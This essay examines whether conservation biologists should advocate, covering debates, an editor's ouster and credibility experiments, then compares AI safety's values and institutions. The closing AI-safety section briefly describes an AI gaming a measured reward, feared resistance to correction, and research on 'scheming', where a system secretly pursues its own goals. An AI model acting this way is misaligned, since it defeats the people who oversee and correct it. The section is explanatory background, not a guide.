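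Noss, like Nelson and Vucetich, also says that scientists lose credibility through bad science or dishonesty rather than advocacy. The distinction is sound, but outsiders may not be able to apply it. Paul Ehrlich was advocating when he wrongly predicted that half of all species would be gone by 2000, and a skeptic had no reason to blame the error and not the advocacy.

Scientists may also lose funding because of advocacy, although keeping to the facts doesn't always protect them. Brussard and Tull describe the Fish Passage Center, whose staff counted fish at dams on the Snake and Columbia rivers. After a federal judge relied on the center's data and recommendations to order more water released for the fish, Senator Larry Craig of Idaho had its funding cut, though an appeals court temporarily blocked the cut.

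### The Ibsen predicament

A field with a mission can also mislead people through what it doesn't publish. This is the danger in Steel's Ibsen predicament, where a community has reason to hide the harm done by an activity it values. In Ibsen's play, a doctor discovers that the baths his town depends on are contaminated, and the townspeople turn on him.

Parks that displace people create this predicament only if they would lose a lot of support once the harm became widely known. Koot and colleagues (2025) argue that intimidating social scientists who study conservation suppresses critical views and makes conservation less effective and less just. If they are right, some conservationists are behaving like Ibsen's townspeople. But the field's leading journal, *Conservation Biology*, published their article.

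Reviewers can also keep unwelcome results out of print. In 2013 the Canadian ecologist Mark Vellend sent *Nature* an analysis of many earlier studies. His analysis challenged the belief that local landscapes are losing species as the world as a whole is. *Science advocacy and keeping to the dominant disciplinary narrative* (2017) reprints an account by the journalist Keith Kloor, who reports that the first reviewer argued that the paper should meet a higher standard for acceptance because of its "large policy implications".

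Asking for more evidence can be reasonable when a mistake would do serious harm. But a journal that asks for more only when the news is good will publish too little good news, even if every paper it accepts is correct. In *The Science Police*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Vellend wondered how often reviewers had judged a paper more harshly for the same reason without saying so. Kloor conceded that nobody can know how much this kind of bias affects peer review.

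The Ibsen predicament is a problem for any field with a shared mission, whether or not its members campaign. Campaigning probably makes it worse, because a biologist who has spent years publicly demanding a park has more to lose by reporting that the park failed.

### Why Noss thought values were a good thing

Noss wrote that as a child he felt "sorrow and rage" watching developers destroy the places he loved, and that he vowed to learn enough to defend such places. He thought too few scientists admitted to feelings like these. In his view, a conservation biologist can be objective and still advocate for the diversity of life, as long as she is willing to change her mind when the evidence is compelling.

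Nelson and Vucetich use the example of a judge to explain how a scientist could be both an advocate and impartial. A good judge is partial to justice but impartial about the ruling, which she would change if someone showed that she had misapplied the law. A conservation biologist could likewise be partial to saving species and impartial about whether a particular reserve will save them. This describes well what honest advocacy requires, but a judge's rulings can be appealed, while few people have the time or training to check a biologist's claims.

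Noss's own article shows how hard the standard is to meet. He wrote that "we know, as scientists" that the status quo is producing a sixth mass extinction, a claim biologists still dispute. He also attributed to the "pro-growth element of our society" the view that the diversity of life is worthless. Most people who want to keep a dam see some worth in salmon but want the electricity more.

Noss was right that values can't be removed from science altogether. DesRoches (2021) notes that most philosophers of science now accept that some values besides the pursuit of truth have a legitimate role in it. But this doesn't justify campaigning. Nelson and Vucetich themselves reject the argument that science is a kind of advocacy because both involve values. They compare it to arguing that bats lay eggs because birds do and both can fly. Yet they reason similarly when they say that providing facts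 is routinely advocacy because scientists have to select and interpret the facts. A biologist can choose how to count salmon and tell an official how many are left without telling him what to do about a dam.

### Scientists as citizens

Nelson and Vucetich reviewed the published arguments on both sides and thought that only one was robustly sound. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have some obligation to serve society as scientists.
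2. Advocacy conflicts in some way with science.
3. Advocacy is a valuable activity.
4. Scientists have a moral obligation to be good citizens.
5. Good citizens have an obligation to advocate as well as they can.
6. The conflict with science seldom outweighs that obligation.
7. So scientists should advocate.

The fifth premise is quite demanding, though Nelson and Vucetich call both it and the fourth uncontroversial. Many people vote and pay their taxes but never lobby for anything, and few of us would call them bad citizens. The premise is easier to accept if "advocate" includes assessing policies, as it does in their definition. But then the conclusion is also weaker, and Lackey could accept much of it, since he wanted scientists to assess the consequences of each policy.

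They also say that nobody excuses lawyers, teachers or religious leaders from this obligation, so scientists would need a special reason to be excused. Judges are a better comparison, and they do have such a reason. Under their code of conduct, American federal judges are supposed to stay out of political campaigns, because people on both sides of a case have to be able to trust them. A biologist whom both loggers and environmentalists consult is in a similar position, but one who works openly for a campaigning group is not, so the obligation may differ from one scientist to another.

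Some opponents of advocacy suggest that scientists should advocate only as ordinary citizens, without using their special access and influence. Nelson and Vucetich reply that a scholar's knowledge is no more unfair an advantage than a philanthropist's money. That comparison may weaken their case, because many people think the rich have too much influence on politics, and the United States limits how much anyone can give to a candidate. A better reply is that voters need experts' knowledge to make good decisions. But a biologist who knows how a dam affects salmon has no special insight into how much electricity is worth giving up to protect them.

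Nelson and Vucetich add that scientists who stay silent aren't neutral, because their silence helps whoever already has the most power. This is often true, though a scientist can explain her findings publicly without campaigning. They also compare neutrality about environmental damage to neutrality about child abuse. The comparison assumes that the policy is clearly wrong, but disputes over a dam are usually about whether building it is wrong.

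The sixth premise matters most, and the main defense offered for it is that nobody has shown the drawbacks to be large. That leaves open whether they are small or just hard to measure.

Nelson and Vucetich also discuss a narrower argument, that citizens have an obligation to speak up when silence could lead to great harm. Sherwood Rowland campaigned against chlorofluorocarbons before anyone was certain what damage to the ozone layer would do, because he thought the possible consequences were too severe to wait. Nelson and Vucetich find this argument largely right but too limited. The limit is arguably an advantage, because scientists would campaign only when the stakes are high enough to justify some loss of trust. The argument still depends on scientists' judgement about the harm. Rowland was right about the ozone layer, but the chemist Linus Pauling was wrong when he campaigned for vitamin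 C as a cure-all.

### The editor who removed advocacy

The editors of the journal *Conservation Biology* had to decide how much advocacy belonged in a research paper. The Chronicle Review's *Editor's Ouster Revealed a Split in the Discipline* (2013) describes how Erica Fleishman, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, lost her job as the journal's editor in 2012, after less than three years. She thought scientists should advise governments, and had advised several agencies herself. But when a paper spelled out the policies its authors wanted, as a small minority did, she routinely asked for changes to those lines, sometimes after accepting the paper. She said she never threatened to stop a paper over this wording.

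Akst writes in *To Advocate or Not?*, citing a ScienceInsider report, that the Society for Conservation Biology's governing board decided not to renew the contract of the editor of its journal, *Conservation Biology*, because she tended to remove advocacy statements from papers. The board told her in May. After several members of the editorial board resigned, a new committee met to reconsider the decision, but on 14 June she learned that she would not be staying.

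Fleishman said the dispute was partly about power. Several members of the governing board had proposed a bylaw that would have made her publish their policy statements without peer review. She alerted the editorial board, many people objected, and the bylaw failed. The Chronicle Review suggests that she may have lost her job because of the bylaw's defeat. Both explanations could be true, because the board members who wanted their policy statements in the journal may also have disliked her editing.

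By several estimates, between a third and a half of the editorial board resigned. David Ehrenfeld, the founding editor, was among them, and he had published editorials on values and advocacy alongside the research. His resignation suggests that someone can welcome advocacy in a journal's opinion pages and still support an editor who keeps it out of the papers, although he may instead have been objecting to how the board treated the editor.

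Paul Beier, the Society's president at the time, was a friend of Fleishman's and tried to mediate. He did not oppose advocacy. Writing for the Endangered Species Coalition, he praised the Endangered Species Act for freeing conservation scientists from the "petty obsession with pure objectivity" found in some other disciplines. He later said that the journal would probably publish occasional policy statements by the board without peer review, clearly labeled. Mark Burgman took over as editor in March 2013 and was still editor in 2026.

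### Ways to keep advocacy honest

Scientists can state their values openly, as Noss did. In January 2026 the Society's North American section approved a definition of conservation as a practice "informed by the best evidence-based science" that protects and restores nature, both to ensure equitable benefits and to safeguard nature's value for "all life" (quoted in *A New Definition of Conservation*). The definition makes the section's aims clear, but not which aim takes priority when they conflict.

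Openness answers Lackey's complaint about hidden preferences but doesn't remove bias. A logger who learns that a biologist loves old forests still doesn't know whether her estimate is 5% too gloomy or 50%. Nelson and Vucetich want advocates to state their values and also to use only arguments they believe are sound, even when others would be more persuasive. This rules out some of the field's usual advice. Brussard and Tull recommend telling the right audiences that bats are worth $741,000 a year to cotton farmers in part of Texas. A biologist who believes the figure can honestly cite it, but if she would protect the bats anyway, she should say that too.

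Another safeguard is to separate findings from recommendations. Brussard and Tull did this for the Carson wandering skipper, a rare butterfly whose last known site lay in the path of a planned freeway in Nevada. After two years of monitoring, they told the state's transport department what they knew: the butterfly was already gone from the site, and two other populations survived 50 and 70 miles away. They then said what they thought was likely, that the butterfly would die out unless someone managed those populations. Finally, they gave their opinion that highway money should help pay for this, even though the freeway hadn't caused the loss. The department could have accepted the first two statements and rejected the third, but Brussard and Tull received $200,000. They credit the clear distinctions for this result, though the government had already required the department to address its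 concerns about the butterfly.

Garrard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Beyond advocacy* that debates about advocacy rely on misconceptions about objectivity, including when they contrast advocates with neutral brokers. They point out that medical researchers recognize advocacy as a core skill and take part in public debate more often than conservation scientists do. Most statements are clearly either findings or opinions, as Brussard and Tull's were, even though no sharp line separates the two. Sorting the clear cases is enough to help an official. The main weakness of this safeguard is that it can't reveal what a scientist chose not to study or publish.

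Adversarial review is better at finding omissions. An editor could send a paper with large policy implications to at least one reviewer who would have preferred the opposite result. A paper predicting disaster needs a reviewer who doubts it, just as Vellend's paper needed one who would have been pleased by good news. Editors can also judge a study's methods before anyone knows the results, so that reviewers can't apply stricter standards to results they dislike. The owl evidence was convincing partly because the government had tried hard to discredit it. But that kind of scrutiny takes time and money, and a paper about a beetle whose habitat nobody wants to log will seldom attract it.

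Scientists can also leave advocacy to their professional society. Members of the Ecological Society of America disagreed from its founding in 1915 about whether to campaign for natural areas, and a faction formed The Nature Conservancy in 1951. The Society for Conservation Biology both publishes research and lobbies under the same name. The society's *Clout of Africa* (2007) reports that its board decided to rebuild its policy committee with a representative from each regional section, so that a position would reflect more than one member's views. But Lackey asked whether outsiders would trust a journal whose owner takes sides, and Fleishman's dispute with the board suggests that the risk is real. Founding a separate organization for advocacy, as the ecologists did, protects the journal better.

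The Society's North American section has continued to take positions. In 2026 it asked the White House budget office to withdraw a proposed rule that the section said would replace a merit-based system with one vulnerable to political interference. Brussard and Tull call this kind of action advocacy for science, and a society of scientists is well placed to do it.

Members also sign letters for other groups' campaigns. In December 2025 the Endangered Species Coalition used the section's mailing list to seek signatures for a letter supporting the Endangered Species Act (Thornton, 2025, *FINAL CALL*). A legislator can learn from such a letter how many scientists share a preference. The letter is evidence about extinction only if the signers know the research behind its factual claims, and the legislator can't tell from a list of names which of them do.

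## What studies show about advocacy, credibility and bias

When Lackey and Noss argued about advocacy in 2007, they had little evidence on whether it reduces public trust in scientists. Researchers have since run experiments and surveys on that question, mostly about climate scientists and mostly in the United States. They have done much less research on whether caring about a goal biases a scientist's work. Bias is the more serious charge, because people can trust a scientist who is wrong.

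### Experiments with a fictional scientist

John Kotcher and four colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, and varied what he said. According to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, the six versions ranged from purely informational statements to endorsements of specific policies. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants did not reduce it, and no version affected trust in climate scientists in general.

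So recommending a policy isn't always riskier than reporting a fact, and the choice of policy matters. We can't tell from the experiment why nuclear power was different. The publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary published with the study, but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they like.

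Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested more topics. They divided 2,453 American adults into twelve groups, and each group read part of a newspaper opinion piece by a fictional scientist. He described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, then made either no proposal, a mild one or a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was to require yearly flu shots for everyone. Readers rated his credibility at an average of 5.8 on an eight-point scale. The table shows how much each proposal changed the rating compared with giving information alone.

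| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility. The three statistically significant gains are weaker evidence than this loss, because they passed only the 5% threshold, while the loss passed the 0.1% threshold. If no proposal made any difference, eight comparisons at the 5% threshold would still have roughly a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive.

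The other four results don't show that advocacy is harmless either. Each group had only about 200 people, so the experiment would have missed a real fall in credibility of 0.2 points roughly two times in three, which is again a type II error. Beall and colleagues also found a mistake in their questionnaire, which offered eight buttons but labelled them from 1 to 7.

The controversial proposal for severe weather was to restrict building on the coast. Of the eight proposals, this is the closest to what conservation biologists usually ask for, and it seems to have raised the scientist's credibility. But Beall and colleagues suggest that readers accepted it because few of them owned coastal land, whereas everybody would have had to get the flu shot. If that is right, the result gives little reassurance to a biologist who wants to stop logging near a timber town, because the people most likely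 to lose trust in her are those a logging ban would hurt.

Readers also found the scientist more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. The belief that he wanted to persuade people was never linked to lower credibility. These are correlations, so people who already trusted him may have assumed better motives.

Beall and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to expect climate scientists to inform the public and others to expect them to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust among people who expected information but raised it among people who expected persuasion. This suggests that Soulé may have protected trust in his colleagues by announcing conservation biology's goal, though only among people who have heard of that goal.

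### Protests and arrests

More recent experiments have tested the effects of scientists protesting, and their results conflict. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others he joined it. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests.

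The scientist's involvement didn't lower trust in environmental scientists in general. Dablander and colleagues' results were about 38 times as probable if his involvement made no difference to this trust as if it did (a Bayes factor of about 38). For trust in the scientist himself, the ratio was less than 2, which is hardly any evidence, although his ratings were if anything slightly higher when he joined in. His involvement also didn't change support for drilling.

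Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found that activism can make scientists seem less competent. In their first study, 491 Americans each read about an activist scientist, who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and a non-activist scientist, who gave interviews and public lectures. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, but they agreed with the two about equally.

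In the second study, with 636 Americans, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains, and the other scientist taught and organized lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 on average, compared with 8.15 for the teacher's. They also trusted the activist's field less, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.52. So activism may also reduce trust in colleagues who never protested, which was part of Lackey's worry.

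The profiles differed in more than activism, however. In the first study, the activist said her research was closely aligned with her politics, with no strong divide between them, while the other scientist called herself a neutral expert. In the second, the profile described the teacher as openly answering questions with "evidence-based information". Participants could therefore have rated the first activist lower for mixing politics with research, or the teacher higher for being helpful, even if they didn't object to protest. They also read the two profiles one after the other, which invites a comparison that people rarely make when they see a scientist on the news.

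Thürmer and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that Dablander and colleagues' study included no scientist who stayed out of activism. This is a good explanation for the ratings of the individual scientist, but not for trust in the field, because Dablander and colleagues did ask about environmental scientists after a protest that involved no scientists. Attention may explain more, since only 29% of Dablander and colleagues' participants who had read about the scientist mentioned him or his support for the protest when summarizing the news story in a sentence or two. Thürmer and colleagues' participants could hardly miss the arrest, because they had to rate the person arrested.

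A third experiment, by Ronald Friedman, also found no loss of credibility when a scientist was arrested, and readers became more worried about climate change. But his participants were college students, and *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024) rightly limits the conclusion to them. Thürmer and colleagues note that these students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action.

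The experiments suggest that most ordinary advocacy does little damage to a scientist's credibility with the general public, and that getting arrested probably does more. Even the arrested scientist was still rated well above the middle of the scale.

### Trust among people on the other side

Credibility can fall more than average among the people a scientist most needs to convince. In Thürmer and colleagues' second study, the arrest did more damage among people who were further to the right, trusted science less or did less for the environment. The credibility of the findings fell from 7.79 to 5.98 among participants who didn't consider themselves activists, but only from 8.88 to 8.10 among those who did. The self-described activists' trust in the field barely changed.

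Dablander and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among Republicans and found moderate to strong evidence against one. Republicans trusted environmental scientists least in every version of the story, whether or not a scientist had joined the protest. But party is only a rough guide to who opposes a policy. A better test would ask people about the policy first, then check whether its opponents lose trust in a scientist who supports it.

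In 2017 scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in cities across the United States, and this real protest gave a different result from the experiments. Matthew Motta compared surveys from just before and just after the march and found that liberals' attitudes towards scientists had become more positive and conservatives' more negative, although Dablander and colleagues note that attitudes towards scientific research did not polarize in the same way. Unlike the experiments, the march involved days of news coverage and political opponents who answered back. Participants in the experiments met a made-up scientist once, for a few minutes, and nobody contradicted him, so such experiments can't show what happens when a real biologist campaigns for ten years.

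Scientists can lose opponents' trust even when they keep to the facts. Beall and colleagues cite research by Nisbet, Cooper and Garrett in which both liberals and conservatives trusted scientists less after reading scientific information that challenged their beliefs. A biologist who reports that logging harms owls may lose loggers' trust before she recommends anything, so only the trust she loses beyond that can be attributed to her advocacy.

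*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of what people say they want from scientists. According to Thürmer and colleagues, 54% of people in it supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it, leaving about a quarter undecided. In another survey, 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, with support at 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. Americans who trust science more are also much more likely to want scientists involved. In other countries that link is weaker or even reversed, so the American experiments may be a poor guide to how advocacy would affect the credibility of a biologist in Brazil or Indonesia.

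None of these studies tested judges or legislators, whose trust often matters more to conservation than the public's. A judge hears from experts on both sides and can have them cross-examined, as in the spotted owl cases. A legislator may worry less about whether a scientist is biased than about how voters will react. None of the experiments used a conservation biologist either.

### What scientists themselves are afraid of

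Conservation scientists have written a great deal about this risk. In *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science*, Horton, Peterson and colleagues (2015) analysed 136 publications from 1976 to 2012, mostly by coding their abstracts sentence by sentence. On average, 51% of the text they coded expressed concern about losing scientific credibility, and 11% expressed concern about risks to biodiversity. They had deliberately selected publications about the tension between science and advocacy, so these figures don't show that the field as a whole worries more about its reputation than its mission.

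Horton and colleagues' more useful finding is that the publications gave little space to goodwill, meaning care for other people's well-being. Following Aristotle, they treat goodwill as one of three parts of credibility. It took up 8% of the text, compared with 40% for expertise and 34% for trustworthiness. They advise a biologist who meets ranchers worried about their land to show goodwill first and play down her expertise. Beall and colleagues' results on motives give this advice some support, since readers trusted a scientist who seemed to want to serve the public.

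Horton and colleagues wrote that the arrests of the climatologist James Hansen and the economist Mark Jaccard at protests strengthened public recognition that scientists can advocate without losing credibility. They offered no data on public opinion, and Thürmer and colleagues' experiment with an arrested scientist provides evidence against their claim.

When Messling and colleagues interviewed 27 climate scientists in the United States and 20 in Britain in 2018, several were more afraid of how their colleagues would react to advocacy than of how the public would. One said that a senior researcher had publicly accused him and his friends of seeking fame. Many of the younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy but feared for their careers, and some planned to wait until they had established a reputation. These interviews can't show how common such fears are, but they are evidence against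 Nelson and Vucetich's claim that scientists almost always consider honest work credible. Experiments on the public would not measure how advocacy affects a scientist's standing among colleagues.

One interviewee said that staying quiet had also led people to accuse him of being an advocate for the other side.

### Whether a mission biases the research

A scientist's credibility depends on what other people think of her work, and they may trust it too much or too little. Finding out whether her work is biased requires looking at how she does it. For *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* (2018), Hannah Fraser and four colleagues asked 807 ecologists and evolutionary biologists, whose fields are close to conservation biology, about their own research habits. Of these, 64% said they had at least once left out results because they weren't statistically significant, 42% said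 they had collected more data after checking whether a result was significant, and 51% said they had presented an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it.

Collecting more data biases the result if the researcher stops as soon as she likes the answer. Suppose there is no real effect, and she tests her data after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first significant result. Her chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. If she would publish a decline but keep collecting data after finding no change, those false alarms will mostly be declines.

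These habits don't seem to come from having a mission, though. Evolutionary biologists have less of a stake in saving species than ecologists do, yet more of them admitted collecting extra data (about 51%, compared with 37%). Fraser and colleagues found the overall rates comparable to those in psychology. In a 2012 survey of American psychologists by Leslie John and two colleagues, more than half admitted collecting extra data, though only about a third or fewer admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. A wish to publish could explain the results in all three fields. But surveys like these group people who did something once with people who do it every week, and many ecologists aren't conservation biologists.

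Honest researchers can also reach very different answers from the same data. In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Elliot Gould and colleagues reported what happened when 174 teams analysed one or both of two ecological datasets. Teams used the first to test whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings. Most found that they do, but estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few were in the opposite direction. Teams used the second to test whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant, some positive and others negative.

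This happens outside ecology too. In an earlier project, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found a significant effect and nine didn't.

Few of the analysts probably cared much about the eucalyptus seedlings, so the study shows how much results can vary even when nobody wants a particular answer. A biologist who does want one could choose an analysis that gives it, and every step would look reasonable to a reviewer. Showing that this happens would require evidence that conservation biologists' choices lean in one direction. Critics of the Living Planet Index made a claim of that kind, but it concerns only one index, and the index's producers dispute it. An editor could run a cleaner test by sending reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in whether they report a decline or a recovery.

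Gregory and colleagues ask why there is so little "moral panic" about medicine, whose researchers also share a mission. Part of the answer may be that medicine has rules to control the bias. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. From 2000, researchers generally had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, and only two of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Standard care had also improved, which left new treatments with less to add. But doctors wanted their patients to live just as much before 2000 as after, so a change in motives can't explain the difference.

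## AI safety's values, institutions and funding set beside conservation biology's

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it deals with present systems, such as a chatbot that tells a user how to make a poison, but the field is best known for its concern about future ones. Researchers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which may differ from the behaviour they want. For example, a program trained to raise a shop's customer satisfaction score might learn to send the survey only to people who have just had a refund. The shop can correct this once somebody notices, but many AI safety researchers fear that a far more capable system with a similar flaw would resist correction, and that people could permanently lose control of their future. They call the task of making a system's goals match people's goals "alignment".

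Like conservation biology, AI safety has a declared goal and, in the view of many of its researchers, very little time. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the two fields. The closest is a remark in Campos and Schiff's chapter on AI safety's donors, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that environmentalists can measure their results in wildlife diversity, water quality or carbon dioxide emissions, whereas AI safety's donors have no clear measure of success. Most other parallels between the fields are inferences from two literatures that rarely mention each other.

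### What counts as AI safety

Soulé defined conservation biology in a sentence, but AI safety researchers haven't agreed on a definition of their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three definitions. Under the first, AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. The second limits the field mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The third makes it a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners look for ways an aircraft or a power station could fail and estimate how likely each failure is.

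A study of whether a hiring program treats women unfairly counts as AI safety under the first definition but hardly under the second. A philosopher's argument that advanced systems would tend to seek power counts under the first two but not the third, because it doesn't use engineering methods. The third definition also excludes a proposal to license companies that train very large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think researchers often profess the first definition but work by the second. They want the field to adopt the first in practice, because they think it best explains what existing projects have in common and would do the most to reduce harm. Definitions affect who gets grants and which experts officials consult, so a narrow one can exclude people who know about bias or surveillance. That is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't help a funder divide a budget between work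 on unfair hiring and work on human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say funders should judge each project on its merits, which requires some way of comparing the two harms. Kareiva and Marvier faced the same difficulty when they asked conservationists to pursue biodiversity and economic gains together.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that even the broad definition excludes much work on power, legitimacy and justice, because that work isn't about reducing harm. Someone who objects to a government's use of AI because nobody voted for it would still be outside the field.

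### Values without a founding text

AI safety has no full counterpart to Soulé's 1985 article. One candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016). According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it turned earlier philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems. They include how to stop a system from earning its reward by a trick, how to supervise it on tasks that people can't easily check, and how to keep it reliable in conditions unlike its training. Like Soulé's functional postulates, the list describes how things go wrong, but it has no normative postulates alongside it.

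AI safety's values have different origins from conservation biology's. Campos and Schiff trace them to transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future; the rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly; and effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Yudkowsky's organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people, and turned to the dangers in 2005. Conservation biology has no similar history, because Soulé and his colleagues never tried to speed up habitat loss.

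AI safety's goal is easier to defend than Soulé's. Few people need persuading that humanity should survive, while many need persuading that a rare beetle should, so in this respect AI safety seems closer to medicine. People disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much a small chance of one should count. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who might ever live, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any sacrifice, as it would for someone who considers a species infinitely valuable.

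A researcher can take the risk from AI seriously without counting future people. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety holds a strong form of longtermism, the view that the far future matters most. Critics can easily make that mistake because the field's values are scattered across books, forum posts and mission statements, whereas critics of conservation biology could look up what Soulé had written.

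### The split with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and the concentration of power. According to Roytburg and Miller, these researchers complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI systems are already harming, while engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

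*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and, citing Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connects AI safety's intellectual roots to eugenics. The charge is mainly relevant to who decides which harms come first, a question that indigenous groups also raised with the large conservation organizations. It doesn't make advanced AI any less dangerous, because an idea's origins can't show whether it is true.

Soulé and Kareiva also disagreed about their field's mission, including whether to protect people or other species. But AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly want to protect people, so they should find it easier to cooperate. A method that reveals why a model made a decision could help both a rejected job applicant and a researcher looking for signs of deception.

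In practice, the two camps seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the camps. But their figures also show that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the camps may be less separate than the collaboration rate suggests.

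Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field. They classified 95.4% as "disengagement", 59 papers as serious attempts to bridge the two fields and 32 as confrontation. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can get the label just by never mentioning the other field. A specialist in speech recognition may have had no reason to mention it, just as most papers on otter genetics presumably don't mention new conservation. When Sandbrook and colleagues asked conservationists for their views, most supported both sides of their field's dispute. We can't tell from a count of papers whether AI researchers would do the same.

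### Forums and fellowships in place of a society

Conservation biologists voted to form a society in 1985 and had a journal two years later, whereas AI safety grew for two decades without a central society or journal. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) found that AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the big machine learning conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that the field still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The newer International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference that covers both AI safety and AI ethics.

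In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) write that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the AI safety community together. They imagine a student who reads about superintelligence in a university club, chooses a career to reduce the risk, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. By then the same community has influenced her beliefs, her job and her reading. Soulé's recruits also shared values, but most of them already had careers in biology when he phoned them.

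AI safety's main forum is LessWrong, which grew around Yudkowsky's writings. Authors can join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, only after gaining the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. This account comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news site that gets most of its money from the field's largest funder. Transformer also reports that applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Conservation's Smith fellowships are similar but take people who already have doctorates.

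The main advantage of forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But the people who comment on forums mostly share the author's outlook. Reviewers for conservation journals often do too, but an editor can send a paper to a sceptic and wait for the answer, whereas sceptics on a forum comment only if they choose to.

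Some researchers fear that this has already distorted the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Transformer quotes their warning that a small, tight-knit group of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon may read too much into what a model does. They compare this risk to the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes fifty years ago.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles, including independent verification. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie concludes that such checks can't be common, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing one ends at 28%. But only one person coded the papers, and a replication normally appears after the paper it tests,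 so authors in any field could seldom cite one. The absence of outside audits is stronger evidence, since a company or university can arrange an audit before publication. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations.

Members of the Society for Conservation Biology voted to adopt its code. AI safety has no comparable society, so Navaie has to persuade conferences, funders and companies separately. Each has a reason to wait, because the first to adopt strict rules will be at a disadvantage against its rivals.

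### Relations with academic machine learning

Conservation biology's founders included well-known professors, and they brought theory that other biologists respected. AI safety started further from academic computer science. Campos and Schiff write that only a minority of people at MIRI and at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had a background in technical AI research. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Experimental work such as *Concrete Problems* helped change that, and the subject is now popular with students.

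Some academics still complain that newcomers to AI safety rediscover methods language researchers already had, because they don't take part in the usual conferences. Wildlife managers made much the same complaint about conservation biology, that it was old wine in a new bottle. Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at these conferences, and one was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

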